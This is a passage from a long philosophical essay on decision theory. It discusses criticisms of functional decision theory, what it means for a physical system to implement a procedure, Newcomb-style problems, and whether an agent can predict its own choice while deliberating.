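If "−" means the same in the foreign land as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two machines carry out different procedures. If people there put "−" in front of *positive* numbers, both machines carry out the same procedure and only the notation differs. Nothing in the circuits favours either reading. MacAskill thinks that whether a predictor's simulation of you carries out your procedure likewise depends on how its symbols are interpreted. FDT would then recommend taking one box if the simulation does carry out your procedure, and both boxes if it doesn't.

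One commenter on the online version of the essay replies that the calculators are plainly *isomorphic*, meaning that each possible display of one corresponds to exactly one display of the other. Likewise, a simulation might print "deux boîtes" where you would say "two boxes". The decision problem specifies what the predictor does after each printout, and this determines the right translation.

This reply works against the calculator example. When the ordinary machine shows 5, the foreign one shows −5 whatever "−" means abroad, so you could predict one display from the other without interpreting the symbol. FDT needs only a graph in which both displays depend on the same calculation. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this in 2010, when he said that the simulation need only correspond to Andy.

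MacAskill's next point is more difficult to answer. On most accounts, a physical thing carries out a procedure if its physical states can be mapped to the procedure's steps, and such mappings are easy to find. Suppose that your procedure goes through three steps and returns "cooperate", while a cloud outside passes through three shapes. We can map each shape to one of the steps, and under that mapping the cloud has carried out your procedure. MacAskill's own example is some part of the US economy that happens to match FDT's algorithm. If FDT had returned a different output, the economy would then have been different too, and an agent choosing between boxes would have to take that into account.

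A commenter on MacAskill's draft agreed that this would be unacceptable and called the problem one of the main obstacles to a satisfying account, but added that other theories also need facts about computation. For instance, if whether an animal is suffering depends on which computations its brain is carrying out, there needs to be a fact about which computations those are. Many of FDT's critics therefore share the problem, but that doesn't solve it.

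Even if we know which procedure an agent carries out, we may not know what depends on it. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that you are Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box. This predictor isn't running or representing your procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, and several of its supporters accept that. But there could be many predictors between this one and a perfect simulator, each slightly more sophisticated than the last, and FDT's advice must suddenly switch somewhere along the series. Supporters reply that good advice often switches at a threshold, as when a traveller changes hotels because the other has become slightly cheaper. But the traveller knows both prices, while FDT has no agreed way to measure how far a crude prediction depends on the agent's procedure.

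### Starting from the abstraction

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, the researcher John Wentworth instead starts by treating "agent" as an abstraction, a high-level description that leaves out most of what is going on. When we call a system an agent, we say that some variable takes whatever value maximises a certain quantity, without saying how the system works this out. We can then ask when the description is valid, meaning which questions we can use it to answer correctly.

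Astronomers treat distant stars as points with a mass, a position and a momentum. This gives the right answers about their orbits because, once we have those three facts, the gas inside one star carries almost no further information about the gas inside another. The approximation fails if two stars come close enough to tear each other apart. Wentworth's general condition is that the details an abstraction leaves out should be independent of one another, given the facts it keeps.

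Two instances of one program don't meet this condition if we describe them as two agents. The descriptions leave out how each instance does its calculation, but anyone who examined the workings of one would learn about those of the other. Describing both instances as a single agent removes the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares reach a similar conclusion, but Wentworth starts by asking how to describe the system accurately, not what an agent ought to do.

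His approach also suggests how the atomic and agent-level descriptions can both be right. A commenter said that when we model people as agents, we use a model that we know some low-level facts contradict. Wentworth replied that those facts don't contradict the model, because it is valid only for certain questions. On this view, saying that a woman chose tea doesn't conflict with an account of the particles in her brain, just as describing a star's orbit doesn't conflict with describing its weather.

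The approach gives a sensible answer about MacAskill's calculators. They have almost the same circuits, so knowing how one works tells us a great deal about the other, whatever "−" means. But it seems to give the wrong answer about two calculators that humans and aliens designed independently. Their circuits may have nothing in common, in which case Wentworth's condition gives no reason to group them, even though their answers will always agree. Wentworth lists this problem himself, with the example of two instances that come to perform the same function through convergent evolution.

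Wentworth considers another gap even more serious. The twins' winnings depend only on what each twin does, not on how their circuits work, so it is unclear why either should care that a description leaves out a correlation between the circuits. He calls it "kind of embarrassing" that he can't yet say why. As it stands, the proposal explains why someone studying the twins might describe them as one agent, but it doesn't give the twins a reason to cooperate.

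### Defining which computations a universe contains

Vanessa Kosoy, working with Alexander Appel, has tried to define when a universe runs a program. Kosoy explains the theory in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent may use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each policy by its worst case in the set.

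In this theory, a hypothesis is a joint belief about the history of the physical universe and the outputs of all possible programs. We test whether the universe runs a program that returns 0 or 1 by comparing what the physical world would be like if the program returned 0 with what it would be like if it returned 1. If the two worlds have nothing in common, the universe runs the program. If they are the same, we have no reason to think it does. If they partly overlap, the amount of overlap determines the probability that the universe runs the program.

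Suppose a computer runs the program and shows the result on a screen. The screen would show 0 if the program returned 0 and 1 if it returned 1, so the universe runs the program. If the screen is unreliable and shows the wrong digit one time in ten, either digit can appear whatever the program returns, and the probability is below one. A cloud outside the window would look the same whatever the program returned, so it provides no evidence that the program is running. We can still invent a code that matches the cloud's shapes to the program's steps, but we would have needed a different code if the program had returned something else.

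Kosoy's test also means we don't have to decide which program MacAskill's foreign calculator runs. If 2 + 3 had a different answer, the calculator would have displayed something different, so it runs a program for addition. By the same reasoning, it also runs a program that adds and then reverses the sign, and so does the ordinary calculator. The outputs of the two programs always change together, so it is harmless to say that both machines run both programs.

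An agent in this theory locates itself in the world by looking for places where its own program is running. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers different outputs its program could give on the input "red room", such as raising the left hand or the right. It then asks whether the physical world would differ depending on the output. If it would, the hypothesis implies that the program receives that input somewhere, and so that the agent sees a red room.

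The number of copies makes no difference, and Kosoy doesn't think that number is well defined. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies. It is less clear whether there are two if the servers stand side by side, or if a single machine calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. This position agrees with Soares's view that no further fact makes one of several identical instances "you".

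Under this definition, however, an agent can be certain that a program is running but never that it isn't. Any description of the universe might have a more detailed one beneath it, and the program could be running there. A correspondence alone between the US economy and a decision procedure would no longer count as running the procedure, but the agent could never rule out that the economy, or anything else, was running it in some hidden way. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it also can't usefully prefer that a program not run. If a program amounted to somebody's suffering, the agent couldn't simply want it to stop. Kosoy describes this restriction as the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework.

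The definition also doesn't derive computations from physics alone. The comparison between the two cases relies on the agent's beliefs about how the physical world depends on the outputs of programs. The agent starts with a preference for simple hypotheses and improves its beliefs through experience, for example by running programs and watching the screen. MacAskill could object that this only moves the choice of interpretation into the agent's starting beliefs. A preference for simplicity will count against a hypothesis that uses an elaborate code to tie the economy to somebody's decision, but that preference is a rule about what to believe, not a fact about the economy.

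This may be good enough for someone who wants to know how to play against her twin. She needs a model of what depends on her procedure, and she can check parts of that model by seeing whether the twin's choices match her own. But this is less satisfactory as an account of what an agent *is*, because two observers who started with different beliefs could agree about the position of every atom in a distant machine and still disagree about whether the machine was her.

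## Does decision theory judge acts or the procedures that produce them?

A woman may doubt that she *is* her decision procedure and still want to have a good one. But a good procedure can produce an act that looks irrational on a particular occasion, and it then matters which of these questions a decision theorist is asking:

- Which act is rational for an agent now, given what she believes and wants?
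- Which procedure should she follow in making her decisions?
- Which procedure would a designer build into an agent?

A designer has powers that an agent lacks. If a predictor bases its forecast on an agent's blueprint, the designer can still influence the forecast, but the finished agent can't. The designer can also decide what the agent will want.

### Standards and procedures

MacAskill uses chess to explain the distinction in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A player wins by checkmating the opponent's king, but a beginner who thinks only about checkmate will play badly. She does better by following rules such as "don't get your queen out too early". Checkmate is the standard of success, and the rules are a procedure for meeting it. Similarly, an act utilitarian thinks the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but she may do more good by almost never lying than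 by calculating the effects of each lie.

A *standard of right choice* says what makes an act rational, however the agent arrives at it. MacAskill treats CDT and EDT as standards, not as procedures for making decisions. Nobody could calculate the expected utility of every possible act at every moment, and he is glad to rely on rough rules instead. He says academic decision theorists mostly ask which acts are rational, while the online community around FDT is more interested in what sort of agent to be. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as asking which procedure would benefit an agent most over her lifetime, and then judging her acts by whether they fit that procedure. If so, FDT addresses a different question from its rivals.

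*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the complaint more bluntly, saying that decision theories are about rational choice, not about how to program an AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares subtitled their paper "A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality", so they do mean to say which choices are rational, and they think an agent's success is evidence about this.

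Philosophers also disagree about how far setting a standard for choices can be separated from guiding deliberation. José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality* argues that a theory can set a standard for people's choices only if they can use it to deliberate. Buchak (2009), in a review with the same title, is not convinced, because we also assess, for example, whether people overlooked an option, and they can't take an option into account if it hasn't occurred to them.

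### Measuring success

The argument from success starts from the fact that one-boxers tend to end up richer. Let *r* be the probability that the predictor forecasts an agent's choice correctly, whichever choice she makes. The average winnings are then:

One-boxers: r × $1,000,000

Two-boxers: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

This is the same calculation EDT uses, so one-boxers do better on average when *r* exceeds 0.5005. If *r* is 0.6, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers average $401,000. But we can also ask what each group would have averaged if its members had made the other choice after the predictor filled the boxes.

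| | Boxes prepared for one-boxers (60% full) | Boxes prepared for two-boxers (40% full) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Take both | $601,000 | $401,000 |

Taking both boxes adds $1,000 in either column. But one-boxers who take one box (top left) get $199,000 more than two-boxers who take both (bottom right).

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, describes these comparisons as experiments with different independent variables, where the independent variable is the thing the experimenter changes. If the experimenter changes only the act, and holds fixed everything the act doesn't cause, two-boxing wins. If the experimenter changes the agent's decision theory, and lets the predictor respond, the theories that recommend one-boxing win. Greene argues that decision theorists, like scientists testing medicines, should judge a theory by its results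 and work out the principles behind it afterwards.

Averages alone are not enough, however. In Yudkowsky's example of the gene and the chewing gum, chewers die far more often than non-chewers, even though gum protects people. In a similar case about smoking, Greene imagines an experiment in which the condition that causes cancer arises independently of which theory people follow. A theory that forbids smoking then prevents no cancer and deprives its followers of the pleasure of smoking. By this measure, the most successful theory recommends both smoking and one-boxing.

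Two-boxers sometimes reply that the predictor rewards irrationality. Greene answers that it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning. He also finds it odd that being rational should be a handicap for someone with accurate beliefs, unlimited reasoning ability and no bad luck. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether we should hide decision theory textbooks from people we love, in case they adopt the "correct" theory and do worse.

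That is a good reason to hope a daughter will be a one-boxer. To conclude that she would also be rational to take one box, we need the further premise that an act is rational if the best procedure recommends it.

### Dispositions, resolutions and strategies

In 1986, the philosopher David Gauthier defended a premise of this kind, that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it later. In Greene's version, if following a plan maximises expected utility at one time, the agent should carry out the plan's later steps when they come due. A plan to take one box is worth about $1,000,000 before the prediction but costs the agent $1,000 after it. Greene objects that Gauthier doesn't specify which time matters.

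Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that an agent should keep the resolutions she has actually made. This helps someone who learns about the predictor in advance and resolves to take one box. Someone who first hears of the prediction when she sees the boxes has made no resolution, so on McClennen's theory she should take both.

Christopher Meacham considered a theory in 2010 that replaces actual resolutions with hypothetical ones. An agent follows the strategy she would have bound herself to on the basis of her *initial credences*, the ones she would have before getting any evidence. But if she evaluates strategies by what they cause, she needs to know whether the prediction has already happened. Suppose that it happens at noon on 1 July 2017. An agent without any evidence doesn't know what day it is. Let *p* be her initial credence that it is earlier than that. With a nearly perfect predictor,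 binding herself to one box gains $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and loses $1,000 if it isn't. She should do it only if

p × $999,000 > (1 − p) × $1,000,

which means that *p* must be more than 0.001. Greene doubts that such credences have definite values. He suggests that FDT might avoid the problem, because it compares the outputs of a procedure without asking when anything happens.

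Even if we settled on a time, we would need to know what situations the agent is likely to face. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a game called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but a demon has put the million in the opaque box only if she thinks you would take both boxes in the original game. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game. People who would two-box in the original leave with $1,001,000, and people who would one-box leave with $1,000. If the demon and the original predictor are both perfect, a disposition to one-box pays better only if the original game is at least slightly more likely than the new one.

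Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how agents behave in the problem at hand. This excludes Newcomb's Revenge. Greene's test excludes only problems that reward or punish an agent for the theory she follows, so it seems to allow Newcomb's Revenge. One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the original game matters more because it resembles everyday life, where people often judge someone's character to decide whether to trust her, and where trustworthiness is rarely punished. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and their reputations, so they may have reasons to cooperate besides the cash prizes. The argument from success therefore depends partly on facts about the world that aren't part of the theory of rational choice.

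### When the threat is carried out

Suppose that a woman never gives in to blackmail, and that blackmailers can usually tell who would pay. Say they threaten 90% of people who would pay and 1% of people who wouldn't. Paying costs $100, and a blackmailer who isn't paid does $5,000 worth of damage. The expected loss is 0.9 × $100 = $90 for someone who would pay and 0.01 × $5,000 = $50 for someone who wouldn't, so it is better to be someone who refuses. But if a blackmailer misjudges her and threatens her anyway, she loses $5,000 by refusing and saves only $100.

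Causal decision theorists can say that her disposition is good but that refusing is still foolish. MacAskill proposes a general version of this view called *global* CDT, which applies the causal standard separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else we want to evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, because other people can tell what sort of person you are. These judgements are consistent because one is about the act and the other is about the person.

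Gauthier later weakened his position on threats. By 1993, according to Greene, he thought that carrying out a plan was rational only if it left the agent better off than if she had never adopted the plan. This condition still favours keeping a promise that has earned her something in return, but not refusing the blackmailer, because she would be $4,900 better off if she had never committed herself to refusing and had simply paid.

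MacAskill's most extreme example is a choice between two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take the box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she forecast that you would take the right one. If she had forecast the left, she would have left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again. FDT recommends the left box. Judged in advance, a policy of taking the left box saves $100 almost every time, and is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should recommend the better option when people are certain what each option will bring.

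Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that whoever describes a decision problem should also have in mind how agents get into it. We can then judge a policy by the probabilities in that set-up, which overwhelmingly favour the left box. MacAskill objects that judging by earlier probabilities would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but then found she liked hummus better, would have to choose avocado. Demski answers that the best policy in advance is to choose whichever she turns out to prefer. In this case, judging policies in advance gives the same advice as using the new evidence, because the contents of the sandwiches don't depend on what anyone would do after tasting them. The two methods can disagree when a predictor responds to what the agent *would* do on seeing the evidence.

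This answers the objection about sandwiches, but it doesn't give the person looking at the bomb a reason to take it. A chess player with a good rule against moving her queen early should still break it if she can give checkmate on the fourth move. A defender of FDT can reply that the chess player loses nothing by being ready to make exceptions, whereas anyone who would make an exception for the bomb will almost certainly have to pay the $100. But that is a reason to be someone who makes no exceptions, and a causal decision theorist already accepts it.

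Designers don't have to choose between these judgements, since they can change an agent's aims. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests building an agent that follows CDT but has a strong sense of pride. If it would rather suffer than submit, refusing blackmail is rational even by CDT's standard. Similarly, twins would cooperate if each cared about the other's prison sentence. These changes wouldn't make an agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that problem practically never arises in worlds like ours.

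### How do you become an FDT agent?

Someone who is convinced that FDT agents do better still has to become one. If she does so before the predictor studies her, CDT recommends it, because changing her disposition will help cause the million to be in the box. If the predictor has already finished, adopting FDT only loses her $1,000. A defender of FDT might say that if she is now persuaded, the predictor probably foresaw it. Her conversion would then be evidence that the million is in the box, but a causal decision theorist will reply that one-boxing is also evidence of this without causing it. Adopting a theory is an act too, so telling her to adopt FDT raises the same dispute as telling her to one-box.

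So an agent who used CDT to redesign herself wouldn't quite become an FDT agent. She would design herself to take one box if a predictor studied her after the change, but both boxes if it studied her before. A designer who acts before any predictor does doesn't face this complication. Greene accepts a related limit. If the forecast comes before an agent is born, no theory she adopts can influence it, and a test of what leads to good outcomes is then a test of whatever produced her.

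According to *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, the problem needs no new theory. The right choice depends on when you are deciding. You should commit to one box beforehand if you can, but take both if you are already facing the boxes. Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if the planner will later want to abandon it, and the essay's main comparison is with central banking. A central bank would like people to expect low inflation. Once they have set wages on that basis, it can raise employment for a while by letting prices rise faster. But people foresee this and expect high inflation from the start, so the bank gets high inflation with no gain in employment. Surprise inflation corresponds to taking both boxes when the million is there, and expected inflation corresponds to leaving with only the $1,000. Weber (2016), in *A Robust Resolution of Newcomb's Paradox*,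 also connects the problem with commitment, and gives the predictor its own payoffs.

The comparison explains why the same person might want to one-box on Monday and two-box on Friday without changing what she values, but it doesn't cover every case. David Lewis says in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the forecast could just as well come at the same time as the choice, or later, as long as the choice has no effect on it. An early commitment might still influence the forecast in those versions. But if humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe have independently arrived at the same procedure, no commitment by one could ever have affected the other.

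A commenter on the essay argued that programmers who build an AI are deciding beforehand, so they know they want it to take one box. But they still need a general procedure that will do the equivalent in situations they haven't foreseen, and advice to commit doesn't provide one.

### Keeping faith with an earlier self

Schwarz accepts that an ideally rational agent might have the power to bind her future self, and should use it if she learns of Newcomb's problem early enough. But he says she would then take one box like an automaton, without deciding anything at the time. He concludes that a rational agent might end up one-boxing even though nobody can rationally *decide* to one-box. Panickssery says much the same about people who bind themselves.

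This seems too strict as an account of keeping a resolution. Someone who resolved to stop drinking may think about a drink, notice that she wants one and decline it because of her resolution, all without becoming an automaton. But Buchak identifies a problem with treating her old resolution as an independent reason. If she now wants to respect her earlier preferences, she is acting on a present preference. If she doesn't, it is hard to see what would move her to defer to them.

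Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, treat a decision as something that takes time. They compare it to a golf swing, which needs a follow-through to be effective even though the ball has already gone by then. They argue that a rational person's intentions and other mental states fit together over time, and that this coherence links her choice to the forecast through a common cause. They conclude that the standard argument for taking both boxes is mistaken. The comparison shows why a person can't easily plan to be a one-boxer and also plan to switch at the last minute. But a lifelong two-boxer is coherent too, and someone who had never thought about such problems may have no earlier intention to follow through on.

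We could also give up the claim that FDT is a theory of rational acts and recast it as a theory of commitment. An agent would promise herself, once and for all, to do in each situation whatever she would have wanted to commit to beforehand. She then refuses the blackmailer's demand out of loyalty to her past self, and can admit that refusing is a mistake by the ordinary standard. She would act much like an FDT agent without having to claim that her act affects a forecast that has already been made.

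This version explains how someone might become such an agent, since people can make firm resolutions. It also makes the drawback clearer. But it has the same difficulties as before. If only actual commitments count, a person who never made the promise has no reason to refuse. If hypothetical ones count, she needs to know when in the past she should imagine making them, and with what evidence. Buchak's question also remains, because a woman who can see the bomb may no longer care about loyalty to someone who didn't expect it.

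### Is there a fact about which theory is better?

If the answer depends on what we evaluate and from when, perhaps no theory is simply the best. *Decision Theory Anti-realism* argues that "better decision theory" has no single meaning. To compare theories by their results, we have to ask what would happen if agents acted or reasoned differently, and there are many ways to ask. The essay lists eight. Some compare acts or the agents who choose them, and others compare agents' programming or the people who programmed them. Three are enough to show the difference:

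| What we compare | Newcomb's problem | Gum and the gene |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen if a miracle overrode the agent's programming at the moment of choice | Take both boxes | Chew |
| How actual agents do, grouped by what they choose | Take one box | Don't chew |
| What would happen if a miracle changed the agent's programming when it was first set up | Take one box | Chew |

(The last row assumes that the predictor studies the agent after the change, and that the change doesn't affect her genes.) CDT agrees with the first row, EDT with the second, and FDT with the third. The essay's final reading compares programmers by the theory they accept. In an ordinary Newcomb's problem, they may do equally well. A programmer who accepts CDT and one who accepts EDT would both build a one-boxer, as long as the predictor hadn't yet studied the agent. On this view, the best theory follows almost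 by definition once we say which comparison we want, so arguing about which theory is *really* best is like arguing about the best programming language.

The essay supports this with the example of a man falling from the Empire State Building. Under "Floating Decision Theory", he should float gently to the ground as he passes the fifth floor. We wouldn't praise the theory for this, because floating isn't a real option, and the essay claims that a predictable agent's other choice is equally unreal. The comparison is weak because the man would still fall if his decision procedure returned "float", whereas an agent whose procedure returned "one box" would take one box.

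The argument about the different readings is more persuasive, and it undermines any unexplained claim that one theory "gets the most utility." One commenter replied that people once had many ways of thinking about materials, each useful for something, until modern chemistry replaced them with a far better one. Decision theorists might make a similar discovery. But chemists could agree on what they wanted to explain, while two-boxers and one-boxers disagree about which results should count.

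Two people could agree on the answers to all eight questions and still choose differently when faced with the bomb. One pays $100, and the other takes the left box and dies. Because they act differently, their disagreement can't be only about the meaning of "better". An anti-realist can accept this and say that they care about different things, as two people might differ over whether to keep a promise to the dead. A realist has to show that one of them is making a mistake, and can't do so by pointing to the results, since they already agree about those.

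## Can an agent predict its own choice while making it?

Someone who has read about Newcomb's problem may be 90% confident that she would take one box, or that a friend would. But many philosophers think that she can't, or shouldn't, have such an opinion about a choice she is in the middle of making. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view is that deliberation crowds out prediction. If this is right, then while a person deliberates, her beliefs about the world leave out what she will choose. That might explain how her options can be open to her even if physics allows only one.

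### No probabilities for acts

In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) turned the view into a rule for modeling decisions. A model must not give the agent any credences about the acts she is currently deciding on, apart from trivial ones such as a credence of 1 that she does something given that she does it. Spohn could say that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, because he was really predicting that the weather would be cold and that nobody would offer him 1,000 marks to do it. Once he had to decide whether to wear them, the remark would be out of place.

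Spohn's main argument is that an agent doesn't need these credences to choose. She needs to know what each act might lead to and how much she would like it. She then picks the act she likes best, however likely she was to pick it. In a later paper, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn accepts that she can easily predict her act once she has found the best one, but this prediction follows from her decision and adds nothing to it.

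The rule excludes more than it seems to. In Newcomb's problem, let *x* be the agent's credence that she will take one box and *q* her credence that the opaque box is full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then

q = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), so x = (q − 0.01) / 0.98.

If an agent's credence about the box, *q*, is 0.5, her credence about her choice, *x*, must be 0.5 too. So if she has a credence about the box, she also has one about her choice, unless she treats the two as unrelated. Spohn accepts this consequence. He allows a model to include a credence like *q* only if the agent regards the event as independent of her acts, which here means ignoring the predictor's record when she thinks about her present choice. According to Neal, Spohn held by 2011 that the agent has in effect decided before the prediction, even if she hasn't yet considered the question, because thinking about it only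 reveals a view she already had.

CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the value of *q*, but in other cases its recommendation depends on how likely the agent thinks she is to choose each act. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has already arranged to meet her in one of the two cities, based on a forecast of where she will be. Suppose that the forecast never fails and that *x* is her credence that she will stay. Her credence that Death is in Damascus is then also *x*, so CDT gives her a chance of survival of 1 − *x* if she stays and *x* if she flees. If she expects to stay, she should flee, but once she expects to flee, she should stay. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) models how her credences change as she deliberates. In one example she ends up with a 0.474 probability of fleeing, where both acts have the same expected utility.

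This is a counterexample to Spohn's claim that credences about acts play no role, at least for this version of CDT. Spohn could reply that the traveller should treat Death's whereabouts as independent of her decision, but she would then be ignoring the connection that makes her situation dangerous.

### From no probabilities to no causes

Spohn also concludes that acts are uncaused, and so free, from the agent's first-person standpoint, even though an observer can correctly say that her beliefs and desires caused them. In a standard causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects, and every effect has a probability given its causes. If an act has no probability, no arrow can lead to it, so in the agent's own model her act has effects but no causes.

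One objection is that the agent's model is just the observer's model with some arrows removed. Spohn replies that neither standpoint is more basic, because an observer can't fully explain what people do without considering what it would be rational for them to do. That may be true, but it doesn't make the acts uncaused. A model can leave out things that exist, as a street map can omit the sewers. An agent may have good practical reasons to leave the causes of her choice out of her calculation while knowing that it has some.

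### Betting on your own act

Spohn's other argument is about bets. Someone who will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains is presumably at least 60% confident of rain. But this way of measuring credences fails when the person can decide whether the ticket wins. Suppose Ruth values a cup of tea at $5 and a cup of coffee at $8, and someone offers her a ticket that pays out if she drinks tea.

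| Price | Payout | What tea is worth with the ticket | What she does | Credence in tea this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | $100 | $5 + $4 = $9 | Buys it and drinks tea | At least 96% |
| $1 | $3 | $5 + $2 = $7 | Refuses it and drinks coffee | At most 33% |

No single credence fits both rows. Only the profit matters to Ruth, because she can make the ticket win whenever she likes.

Levi's version of the argument leads to an extreme credence rather than an inconsistent one. Suppose someone offers Ruth a ticket that pays $1 if she drinks coffee. She was going to drink coffee anyway, so she would pay anything up to $1 for the ticket. If her credence equals the highest price in dollars that she would pay, she is certain that she will drink coffee and gives zero probability to drinking tea.

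Herrmann (2023) reviews the replies in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Alan Hájek point out that offering the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. Ruth may have been very unlikely to drink tea until someone offered her a $4 profit for doing so. This is a good reason not to measure her credence with a bet, but it doesn't show that she had no credence before the offer. Rabinowicz adds that Spohn's argument would also rule out predicting what she will drink tomorrow, since she could arrange to win that bet too, but Spohn thinks people can predict their future acts.

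### Levi's argument about options

Levi has another argument that doesn't need bets. Principles of rational choice should rule out some of the things an agent could do. Suppose Ruth has worked out that coffee is best and knows she is rational. She is then certain that she will choose coffee, so every alternative has a probability of zero. If acts with a probability of zero aren't available to her, coffee is her only option, and the principles have ruled out nothing. Levi concludes that someone who uses these principles to assess her own options can't also predict which one she will choose. He contrasts her with a "rational automaton", which can predict its own choices but doesn't use the principles to criticise itself.

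James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, answers that Ruth becomes certain only when she has finished deliberating. Before that, she can have any credence about tea. He also argues that tea remains available after she is certain she won't drink it, because she could still change her mind. Herrmann objects that this gives Ruth a power she is certain she will never use.

Such a power doesn't seem strange, however. In Yudkowsky's sense of "could", a person on a cliff could jump even if she is certain she won't. Levi's step from "she certainly won't" to "she can't" is the weakest part of his argument. But Joyce's reply requires a theory to evaluate an act that the agent is certain she won't perform, which is the difficulty behind the five-and-ten problem.

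### Defying a prediction

One of Panickssery's critics used the example of an agent that is told it will output 5 and outputs 6 instead. If the agent always defies the prediction it is given, any number announced to it will be wrong.

We can describe an agent by what it does after each possible announcement. An announced prediction is correct only if the agent then does what was predicted.

| | Defiant agent | Obliging agent | Committed one-boxer |
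|---|---|---|---|
| Told "you will take one box" | Takes both | Takes one | Takes one |
| Told "you will take both" | Takes one | Takes both | Takes one |
| Correct announcements | None | Either | "One box" |

No predictor, however much it knows about physics, can correctly tell the defiant agent which boxes it will take. This limit applies only to predictions announced to the agent, and only to agents that would defy every such announcement.

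The agent also has to know how to make the announcement false. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow describes two Christmas presents, one containing a toy and the other a lump of coal. You will put a sticker on one of them, and an oracle who can see the future announces that the toy will be in the present with the sticker. Even if you wanted to prove the oracle wrong, you wouldn't know where to put the sticker.

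The defiance argument doesn't show that the agent's choice is undetermined. A two-line program can deterministically defy every announcement. Someone who knew the program could announce "5" but secretly write down "6", and the written prediction would be right every time. The argument depends on the agent reliably defying what it hears, since an agent that defied announcements at random would sometimes make them true.

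The argument also doesn't show that ordinary people can't know what they will choose. If a friend tells a woman that she will accept the job she has always wanted, she has no reason to turn it down just to prove the friend wrong. Newcomb's problem avoids the difficulty because the participant doesn't learn the forecast. Neal allows the participant to know how accurate the predictor is, and perhaps something about its method, but not what it predicted. If she knew the method well enough to apply it to herself, she could work out the forecast and then defy it, so the method couldn't be reliable for participants who would do this. The "chicken rule" relied on the same kind of defiance to stop an agent from proving what it was going to do.

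### Two standpoints

The idea that deliberation and prediction should be kept apart goes back to Immanuel Kant. He tried to make room for freedom in a world governed by natural laws by arguing that scientific methods don't apply to the activity of a rational will. He held that people must act "under the Idea of Freedom". His modern followers usually drop the claim about the limits of science and distinguish two *standpoints*. From the theoretical standpoint, a person is part of nature, and her choices have causes that might allow someone to predict them. From the practical standpoint, she has to decide and must treat the decision as up to her.

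Christine Korsgaard is the best-known modern defender of this idea. She holds that even a person who knew a device was controlling her every move would have to set that knowledge aside and decide what to do as if she were free. Spohn compares his two perspectives to Kant's, though he finds Kant's metaphysics dubious. In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, Rovelli (2024) likewise traces the openness of the future to the perspective of a deliberating agent.

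In *Prediction and Decision*, Pamela Hieronymi argues against the metaphor of standpoints. She starts from a variation on Korsgaard's example. You volunteer for a psychology experiment, and neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you they will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict you will go.

Predicting that you will walk isn't enough to make you walk intentionally. The neuroscientists' chip must make you *decide* to walk, and you will decide because of something you like about walking, not because of evidence that you will do it. Hieronymi and defenders of the two standpoints agree on this, but she denies that you have to forget the prediction in order to decide. You might even decide to leave at once *because* the chip is going to make you walk anyway and you would rather not wait.

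In her terms, whether you *will* walk and whether *to* walk are different questions, and only you can answer the second. Answering one doesn't answer the other, but you can keep both answers in mind.

### Certain, but still up to you

Why does deciding on something you are certain of seem pointless? Hieronymi thinks people confuse being certain with being *impervious*, which means that nothing you decide will make a difference. The two can come apart:

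| | Depends on your decision | Impervious to your decision |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Marrying the partner you love | Dying some day |
| Uncertain | Which of two flats you will rent | Whether a genetic condition, with a 30% risk, becomes a fatal illness |

Deciding not to develop an illness you can't prevent is pointless, even if you don't know whether you will develop it. But you can sensibly decide to marry your partner when you have no doubt that you will, because you will marry only if you decide to. On this view, deliberation requires that the outcome depend on your decision, not that you be uncertain about the outcome. This also explains the mistake in the ancient idle argument, which assumes that if an outcome is certain, your decision can't affect it.

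Hieronymi's opponents might say that you are certain you will marry only because you have already decided. She answers with cases in which the certainty comes from someone else. Suppose your best friend is sure you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgement. You still find the decision difficult, and you don't yet see the reasons for adopting in the way she thinks you will. You don't have to forget what she said as you gradually come to see them, and are more likely to think she knows you well.

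In another of her examples, you pay the neuroscientists to make sure that every morning at 7:30 you decide to go for a walk. One cold morning you get up early, look at the weather and decide to stay on the couch, though you remain confident that they will change your mind. At 7:30 you think you may as well go, and you do. It would be odd to insist that you must have lost confidence in the chip just before deciding.

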